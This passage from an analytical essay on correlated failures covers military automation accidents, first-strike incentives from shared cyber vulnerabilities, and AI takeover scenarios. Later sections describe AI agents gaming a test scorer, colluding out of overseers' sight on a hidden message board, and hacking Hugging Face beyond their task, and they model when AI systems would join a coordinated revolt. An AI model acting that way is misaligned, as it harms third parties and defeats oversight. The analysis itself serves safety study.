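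Scharre illustrates the third step with weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. An Israeli Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one radar because it crashes into its target. A reusable drone with several missiles might patrol for 8 to 24 hours. If all three had the same flaw in their targeting software, the reusable drone could do the most damage before anyone corrected the flaw.

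Identical weapons fail together only if they encounter the same trigger at about the same time. The F-22s failed together because they crossed the date line together. Weapons spread across a front may encounter a rare trigger one at a time, which gives commanders a chance to stop the rest after the first failure. Commanders would lose that chance if an enemy exposed all the weapons to the trigger at once.

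The second step is too strong, because armies train people to act alike. In August 1914 French doctrine favoured attacking in almost any circumstances. On 22 August alone, officers in many places made much the same mistake, and about 27,000 French soldiers died. Even a weak correlation between soldiers' mistakes makes the losses of a large force much harder to predict.

Soldiers still vary more than copies of a program do. Some officers will delay a bad order, and a soldier who sees another get shot can take cover without waiting for a new doctrine. But a mistaken doctrine may last for years, whereas engineers corrected the F-22's code in two days and could install the fix in every aircraft. Scharre's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much harm the weapons do before anyone can stop them. When he wrote, fully autonomous weapons hardly existed, and his main military evidence came from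 the Patriot, which has a crew as well as an automatic mode.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Within two days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile without hurting anyone.

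After the Tornado's loss, commanders had crews keep all their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. This precaution contributed to the next shootdown, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

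Scharre counts two shootdowns in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 per cent, apparently by adding the clash with the F-16. These figures make the Patriot look more dangerous to friendly aircraft than it was. The war involved 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriots may have had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft.

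The weakness in identifying friendly aircraft was well known from training exercises, so it was probably present in many Patriot batteries, but it led to only one shootdown. Scharre credits the crews, who could stop firing once they saw that something was wrong, and thinks a Patriot without human control could have shot down far more aircraft. That is plausible, but the conditions that triggered the fault were also rare. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, so the war doesn't show how often the fault would have recurred.

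### The person as a backup

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It weakens human supervision the way a shared cause of failure weakens a spare machine, because the supervisor tends to be wrong whenever the machine is. Suppose a weapon would misidentify 100 friendly aircraft in a million encounters. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of those errors lets 5 through, while one who approves 90 per cent of them lets 90 through.

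An Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". The crews had learned this trust from the same training and commanders, so another crew with that training would not have been a very independent check. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the Army relied more on the automatic mode while reducing the crews' experience and training. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The official requirement for "positive human control" does little to prevent this, because nobody has defined it clearly and some officials treat a person at the console as enough.

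The Army now teaches crews to question the Patriot's classifications and trains them on incidents like those of 2003. Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. He was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on the Patriot for decades and had argued against its automatic mode. But the events of 2003 fit his warning closely.

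Human supervisors are more useful when they have information or reasoning that the machine lacks. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve many more than five, and he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. A Patriot crew with one minute and a screen of the system's own conclusions had much less to reason with. People can also introduce errors, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied the correct altitude.

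### Three explanations of military accidents

Researchers have long disagreed about whether such accidents are avoidable. In his *normal accident theory*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that they are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal indirectly shut off two pumps, someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. Perrow argues that managers of such systems face a dilemma, because fast failures require central control, but only people close to a complex system understand it well enough to respond.

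Supporters of *high-reliability theory* reply that some organisations handle this dilemma well. They point to the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, where crews learn from small failures, defer to experienced operators and move authority between commanders and the front line as the situation requires.

Ding argues that both theories begin too late because they focus on systems already in service. By then, designers have made most of the decisions that affect safety. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the *waterfall* method, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the product. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive.

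For example, Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis who had served in Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It did not, so operators had to work this out by comparing successive altitudes during combat. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused by touch-screen controls that the Navy had bought without consulting its own specialists in designing equipment for people.

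The Patriot's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 is one of Ding's clearest examples. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, which its computer could not store exactly, and after 100 hours of continuous running it was off by about a third of a second. A Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system looked for the incoming missile in the wrong place, and 28 soldiers died. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The failure came from this known fault and not from a misreading by the crew, so a second battery with the same software and running time would have had the same error.

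Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the surge to 2,627 flights overloaded the planning tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding's account helps explain common-mode failure because it covers decisions made during design, which affect every unit that receives the product and which the two older theories mostly leave out. It is less secure as a general explanation. Ding studied three accidents and one success, all American, and none of the accidents involved software built in Kessel Run's way. Kabul was a single 17-day operation in which an error would probably have diverted an aircraft rather than shot one down. Ding accepts that the causes overlap and are hard to rank, and the false missile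 track of 2003 fits normal accident theory at least as well as it fits his account. Building software in short cycles also means releasing it more often, and a faulty release can reach every machine before anyone notices, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

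## Does shared dependence reward a first strike?

When many units depend on one system, an accident or an enemy can stop them all by disabling it. An enemy that plans to do this may gain most by acting before the fighting starts. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this danger the *capability/vulnerability paradox*. She argues that digital systems make a force stronger while they work, which gives both sides a reason to move first.

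### The paradox

Schneider's main example is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. According to the manufacturer, the old analogue version of the Soviet SA-3 missile system had a 0.5 chance of destroying a target, and a digital upgrade has a 0.72 to 0.99 chance. The digital radar is also easier to use and can receive targets from headquarters. But an enemy can attack its network and software, and operators who have only used the digital version may be unable to recognise and override false data.

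As a force comes to depend on such systems, a weaker enemy may conclude that it can only win by crippling them at the start of a war. The stronger side knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the enemy's means of attack first. Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on imported oil, which an American embargo cut off before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 2016 she thought that few states, if any, were fully dependent on digital systems, but that the United States was moving that way.

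The argument explains why a state would want to strike first if war is coming anyway. It is less convincing about why wars start, because a first strike turns a possible war into a certain one. Suppose a weaker state values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued peace at 0.6. It has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war if the enemy's networks are working, and a 60 per cent chance if a surprise attack has disabled them. Let q be the probability that the surprise attack works, and r the probability that the enemy will attack if the weaker state waits. If the enemy does attack, the weaker state loses its chance of surprise.

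Value of striking first = 0.6q + 0.1(1−q) = 0.1 + 0.5q

Value of waiting = 0.6(1−r) + 0.1r = 0.6 − 0.5r

Striking first is better if r, the risk of war, is greater than 1−q, where q is the chance that the attack works. A state that is 90 per cent sure of its attack should strike if it puts the risk of war above 10 per cent, but if it is only 50 per cent sure, the risk must be above 50 per cent. The threshold is much higher if the enemy can fight almost as well without its networks. If a successful surprise attack raises the weaker state's chance of winning to only 20 per cent, a state that is 90 per cent sure of its attack should wait unless the risk of war is above 82 per cent.

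The numbers are invented, but they show how each side's fear can increase the other's. The risk of war, r, depends partly on how tempted the enemy is to strike first, and the enemy is making the same estimate of its opponent.

### When to use an exploit

An exploit is a method of attacking a system through a flaw in it. Using one often reveals the flaw, so an attacker must decide whether to use it now or save it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) treats this as a choice the attacker faces every year. *Persistence*, P, is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the attacker saves it, and *stealth*, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it.

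The attacker knows this year's stakes, meaning how much it would gain from using the exploit now, but only knows how likely various stakes are in future years. It therefore chooses a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let π be the probability that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The value of the exploit, V, is then

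V = π(G + wSV) + (1−π)wPV

which gives

V = πG / [1 − wP + πw(P−S)]

Suppose an exploit can disable an enemy's satellite modems. The enemy would notice at once, so the exploit's stealth is only 0.1. Its persistence is 0.8, and w is 0.9. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev suggest uneven stakes like these for international affairs, where rare big events matter far more than usual ones.

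| Use the exploit if the stakes are at least | Chance of using it each year | Average gain when used | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 67% | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 50% | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 33% | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| 32 | 17% | 32.0 | 13.9 |

The attacker's best policy is to wait for stakes of 16 or more. In general, the attacker should use the exploit when the stakes exceed w(P−S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk, which is about 10.3 here. Waiting becomes more attractive as persistence rises and less attractive as stealth rises. A few quiet years should therefore not reassure a defender, since the attacker may be saving its exploits for higher stakes.

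The outbreak of war favours using an exploit immediately. The stakes are unusually high, and persistence (the chance that an unused exploit will still work later) falls because the enemy may start changing its passwords, disconnecting equipment or destroying the attacker's own computers. If persistence falls as low as stealth (the chance that an exploit will still work after it is used), the attacker loses nothing by using the exploit, whatever the stakes.

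The model predicts attacks on shared systems in the first hours of a war, but it takes the stakes as given, so it cannot show that an exploit would cause a war. It also has only one player, and both limitations are important in a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller version would include an opponent with its own exploits, and that over very short periods the stakes may depend on recent events.

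Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases provide only modest support for their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed. It was also well hidden. Both facts favor early use under the model, and Stuxnet apparently was used early. But when China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 over a detained fishing captain, it used up a source of pressure that it should have saved, according to the model. Axelrod and Iliev may be right to call this premature, but the model failed to predict one of their four cases. They also judged the stakes in all four after the event.

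### The Viasat attack

A better test came on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes an attack on the American company's satellite internet network in Europe. At about 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which pushed other modems offline. The attackers also entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands that overwrote data in many modems' memory at once. Large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network in the 45 minutes after 6:15 a.m.

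Viasat says the attack disabled "tens of thousands" of modems, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The satellite was unharmed. The coupling factor was the management network, which could send the same destructive command to all the modems.

The attack also cut remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though they could still generate power. According to a comment in MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022), this gave the European Union a pretext to respond. The headline's timing is doubtful because most of the modems failed after the first missiles had landed.

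Accounts of the military effect conflict. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that contracts seen by Reuters show the network served Ukrainian military and police units. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". But that September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect on military communications had not been huge (*Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zero Day). EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also concludes that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

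Zhora's two statements may both be true if the attack cut off many users but the army had other ways to communicate. Ukraine also had reasons to stress the damage in March, when it was seeking help, and to play it down later. The second statement seems more reliable because it is specifically about military operations and he made it after there had been time to assess them.

The attack fits the timing model well, since the attackers used an exploit with little stealth when the stakes were very high. It supports the paradox much less. Russia had already massed its troops, and there is no sign that it invaded because the modems were vulnerable. Disabling them also did not give Russia the advantage that would make a first strike tempting. Just Security's *AcidRain Malware and Viasat Network Downtime in Ukraine* notes that analysts had predicted for years that wars would open with cyberattacks.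 They were right about the timing, but the disruption was smaller than many had expected.

### Wargames on nuclear command

The paradox is most worrying for nuclear weapons, because a government that fears losing control of them might use them early. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

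The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: having an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, learning that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, both, or neither.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
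| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | none supplied | none supplied |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did, and teams that were vulnerable but had no exploit were the least likely to go on alert. Many vulnerable players said doubts about whether their weapons would work made them more cautious. The results contradict the idea that fear of losing control leads to early nuclear use, but support the idea that an opportunity to disable the enemy encourages attack. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario included attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 planned to use a cyber exploit, and 19 of those planned to combine it with other attacks such as air strikes.

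Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. It is hard to infer overconfidence from the teams that received an exploit, because the researchers had told them it was very likely to work. The teams that received none are better evidence, because just over 30 per cent of them still included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command in their plans in the second scenario.

Only about ten teams (9 per cent) used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The teams also faced no live opponent, and only 16 per cent of players said they had nuclear expertise. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The game is also weak evidence about vulnerable conventional forces, since a government that would never use nuclear weapons first might still bomb an enemy's cyber units.

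Some teams responded to vulnerability by automating the decision to launch or by letting lower-ranking commanders make it. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command network, even without a nuclear attack. Under such orders, an accidental failure that looked like an attack could start a nuclear war.

### Why an attacker might hold back

An attacker can rarely be sure that an exploit will work. Testing it on the real target may reveal it, and a copy of the target may differ in some important detail. Microsoft had full access to its own gateway software and still missed a serious defect for more than three months, so an outsider will find it even harder to predict how such a system will fail. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that exploits are clumsy tools for coercion because they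 are so difficult to create and maintain.

The effects may also be brief. Iran seems to have repaired the damage from Stuxnet within two months. A short outage is only worth causing if the attacker can take advantage of it, for example with troops ready to advance. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay point out that this can make matters worse, because a state that expects its exploit to stop working soon has a reason to mobilise its forces and act quickly.

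The enemy may also be able to retaliate without the disabled system. Suppose a nuclear state has missiles, submarines and aircraft that receive orders separately, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all three is 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of retaliation. If all three instead receive their orders through one hub, and the attacker has the same 90 per cent chance of disabling it, the chance of retaliation falls to 10 per cent. A shared hub therefore weakens the deterrent, though most governments would still find a 10 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation far too high.

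The incentive to strike first is therefore strong only if the enemy cannot fight well without the shared system and one attack would disable most of it for long enough to matter. The attacker must also be confident of this, have forces ready, expect to survive any retaliation, and believe that war is likely anyway. Russia had its forces ready in February 2022 and had already chosen war, but Ukraine could still fight without the modems.

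### What AI changes

Recent work suggests that AI could strengthen the incentive to strike first in some ways and weaken it in others. Schneider argues in a 2026 article that the structure of a network matters more than whether it is digital. AI can combine data from many sensors, so losing a few matters less than it used to. But this processing tends to happen in a few large centres, and an attacker who could disable those might blind the enemy before a first strike.

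These centres also often handle data for both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack meant to win a conventional battle could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Separate networks would reduce that danger, but Schneider thinks they could make a deliberate attack on the nuclear network more attractive, because the attacker would know exactly what it was hitting. The safest design in her analysis, separate networks with many small centres and many paths between them, is also the most expensive and least efficient.

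She worries most about attacks that tamper with data. If operators do not understand how an AI system reaches its conclusions, a small amount of false data could make them distrust everything it reports, and forces on high alert might then launch by accident. This is plausible, but the article does not test it directly, and in the wargame distrust mostly made players more cautious. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people who make such decisions. Until researchers run them, the evidence from cyber wargames is only a rough guide.

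AI may also change the timing of attacks by finding flaws faster. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that more searching would lower persistence, because someone else would be more likely to find and report the same flaw. If persistence in the modem example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the best threshold drops from 16 to 4, and the chance that the attacker uses a working exploit in a given year doubles from one in three to two in three. Defenders would face fewer old flaws, but attackers would have less reason to save the remaining ones for a major war.

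## Could a shared failure be impossible to recover from?

Most of the failures described so far ended because something outside them still worked. France and Morocco sent power to Spain, a server in Ghana still held Maersk's data, and L3Harris could block two sites on the FAA's network. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a highly automated society could lose this ability to recover. He calls the danger a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at once.

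### Christiano's argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Automated systems run most of what matters.
2. Many of them share a disposition to stop serving their purpose when conditions change.
3. One shock can trigger that disposition in all of them together.
4. People can then no longer restore control.

Christiano was describing a future society. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he imagines AI systems that run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the checking on other AI systems, because people are too slow and understand too little of what is happening. He thought that if every system trained by deep learning had turned against people in early 2023, people would probably have been all right.

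The second premise comes from how developers train AI. They try out many ways of behaving and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for itself will also score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, so in tests it may behave just like a system that simply does its job. It has a reason to keep behaving well only while people can correct it. Once a large failure would leave people unable to correct such systems, all of them lose that reason at the same time.

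Christiano expects the shock to be something like a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would fail because the situation was unlike anything in their training, and their failures would disrupt other systems. Influence-seeking systems might join in deliberately. In his talk, Christiano compares this to a coup, which nobody wants to join alone but many will join if they expect it to succeed.

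A small calculation shows why this could happen suddenly. Suppose a system gains G if a takeover succeeds, loses L if it fails, and gets nothing if it stays out. Joining is worthwhile if the probability of success, p, is high enough that pG is greater than (1−p)L, which means

p > L/(G+L)

If a system would lose nine times as much from a failed revolt as it would gain from a successful one, it should join only if it thinks success is more than 90 per cent likely. In quiet times, no system expects the others to join, so none does. A war that distracts people makes success more likely, and each system that joins makes it more likely still. A modest shock could therefore move all the systems from obedience to revolt.

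Small failures might not give a useful warning. If developers train systems not to repeat each misdeed they catch, the systems may learn to avoid only the misdeeds that people can catch. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent". In 2019 he had written that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

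### The objections

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments on Christiano's post that readers would misunderstand how the story ends. A Vox article had presented it as social breakdown, while Shulman thought it ended with AI systems controlling armed force that even a united humanity could not overcome. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction. But he expected people to lose control before AI could win a war against all of them, since there are easier ways to fail, and he worried that talk of robot armies would suggest people could solve the problem by uniting. Shulman answered that AI would control the means of force either way.

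Shulman's point matters for recovery because engineers can usually repair a broken machine if nothing stops them from reaching it. He also suggested that the failure might be partial. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. Japan would then have escaped the failure, but perhaps would not be strong enough to reverse it.

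Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, questioned whether the systems would act together. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make such coups likely. Wei Dai replied that a system may expect people to take back its influence if it waits, which makes waiting risky too. The same reasoning makes a first strike tempting to a state that thinks war is coming. Dai added that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without any strong agreement among themselves.

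Ngo accepted that coordination would be fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries, but thought it would be difficult for systems as powerful as companies. About a year later he lowered his confidence in the whole scenario because it was too vague about whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, and about what would stop people from dealing with the systems one by one. This is the most serious of the objections, because nobody can tell how close a society is to the danger without answering those questions.

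### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 partly tested whether AI systems share a disposition to stop serving their purpose. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting known software flaws. Many received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some of these agents, while looking for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for each other.

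METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

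The agents divided up the work. One took over its predecessor's notes and sent hundreds of assignments. Of the 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents developed rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing tasks, but the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the rest. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. Many of the volunteers had little computing budget left or had concluded from an earlier mistake that they would fail anyway, so their L in the calculation above was close to zero. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against Ngo's view that systems with something to lose will hold back.

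Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face because of a shared error. They had already worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required. But they concluded from its published description that a scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not checking how answers were obtained.

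This supports only part of Christiano's second premise. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and almost all continued. But they were trying to get a passing score, not to gain lasting influence. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automated analysis labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

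### The 500 that did not join

Of the 1,200 agents, 500 did not take part, but most of them probably never faced the choice, so their absence is less reassuring than a refusal would be. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. At most about 50 stayed out, so some 450 of the 500 must have been outside this group. METR does not say what they were doing. Many had probably finished before the attack began on 11 July, and others may have arrived late.

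METR describes one clear refusal, in which an agent called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Ethical objections also stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. So the agents did not all have the same limits, but the differences were far too small to stop the attack.

The 700 attackers were also a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, under 4 per cent if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the other agents never used the board, and those with solvable tasks had less reason to look for a way to cheat, so the agents that did not attack did not necessarily have better dispositions.

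### Communication or common training?

Communication between the agents best explains the timing, and in that respect the attack was a cascade. METR found that participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that another agent's way into Hugging Face worked. So many agents are unlikely to have discovered it within hours if they had been working alone. An agent cut off from the board would probably have kept trying to cheat, but not by attacking Hugging Face.

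Common training probably explains why the agents were so ready to join. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seem too brief to make sense to anyone else, and METR thinks this may be because they were similar models doing similar work. They also invented the same things separately. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without either copying the other, and another message board appeared five hours before the main one.

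An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but METR's agreement with the company did not cover whether this training caused the behaviour. The agents' shared situation also mattered, because so many had impossible tasks and the same mistaken belief about the scorer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put models from different developers on one board, and copies of one model on separate machines with no board.

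People did regain control. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. An earlier attempt to solve the problem had failed. On 6 July OpenAI erased a previous message board by replacing the system that held it, but the agents' disposition to create one remained, so new agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

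### Would the safeguards fail together?

Developers hope to prevent such behaviour by combining several alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems do what people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system to give answers that people rate highly.
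- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) has another AI system give the ratings, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable system.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task among AI helpers, then trains a stronger system on what they achieve together.
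- *Representation engineering* finds and changes patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

The table shows which techniques each of their seven conditions could defeat.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or weaker performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
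| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
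| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train AI, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. The last condition is closest to Christiano's second premise, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only that weakness, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading AI system.

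Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. If only 5% of each safeguard's failures came from a cause shared by all ten (a beta factor of 0.05), they would fail together about once in 200 times.

The analysis cannot show which of these figures is closest to the truth. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and they reached their verdicts by argument rather than experiment. Two techniques may share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. The paper is also inconsistent about one technique. Its summary table, which the table above follows, marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both.

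### When repair takes longer than supplies last

An audience member at Christiano's talk asked whether people were already in this position, since a large fraction of humanity might die if the power grid went down. Christiano thought that plausible, and said the striking part of his argument was that AI systems might want to take over. But even without a hostile machine, a failure can be irrecoverable if it outlasts the supplies that keep people alive or disables the tools for repairing it.

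Suppose a faulty update stops 10,000 power, water and fuel sites in one country. Each site needs two days' work by a repair team, and the country has 500 teams. They could repair 100 failed sites in two days, but repairing all 10,000 would take them 40. A common-mode failure therefore does more damage at once and also takes longer to repair, because the country has only enough teams for the separate failures that normally occur.

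How long a stock lasts depends on how much people can still produce without the failed system. If the stock covers S days of normal use and fallback production meets a fraction f of that use, the stock lasts S/(1−f) days.

| Stock | Lasts with no fallback | Shortfall if repair takes 40 days | Lasts if the fallback meets 80% of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for hospital generators | 4 days | 36 days | 20 days |
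| Food | 14 days | 26 days | 70 days |
| Essential medicines | 30 days | 10 days | 150 days |

With no fallback, all three run out before the repair is complete, but with a good one only the fuel does. The order of repair also matters, since the teams could restore the 1,000 most important sites in the first four days. A country whose staff have lost the skill to work by hand has a smaller f, so a much shorter outage would endanger it.

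Now suppose the teams' vans carry enough fuel for ten days, and the depots that refill them need power. By the time the fuel runs out, the teams have repaired 2,500 sites. If these include the depots and their power supply, the teams can refuel and finish on day 40. Otherwise work stops, and the remaining 7,500 sites stay down until fuel arrives from elsewhere. Of two countries with the same number of teams and the same stocks, one might recover by itself and the other might not, depending on which sites they repaired first.

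### When the repair tools need the failed system

Facebook had a mild version of this problem on 4 October 2021, when it, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, published an explanation the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the network between Facebook's data centres instead disconnected them all. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that other computers use to look up Facebook's internet addresses could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew from service, as designed.

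The engineers could not fix this remotely because the network was down and many of their internal tools depended on the same address system. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. The New York Times reported that some employees' badges no longer opened doors. Even then the engineers could not switch everything back on at once, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in power use might have caused new failures.

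Facebook recovered from its circular dependency because engineers could travel to the equipment, get through the doors and work on it directly. Grid operators recover from a similar dependency by using black-start stations, which need no outside power. Facebook's repair would have taken longer if automated vehicles had carried the engineers and an AI system had controlled the doors, and both had depended on Facebook's network.

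Investigators may also have to rely on the AI systems whose failures they are investigating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident produced over a thousand very long transcripts, which METR could not have read by hand in the time available. It gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case failed to say plainly that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. If the model had deliberately protected the other agents, the investigation might have missed the behavior it was meant to find.

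### Losing electricity or industry worldwide

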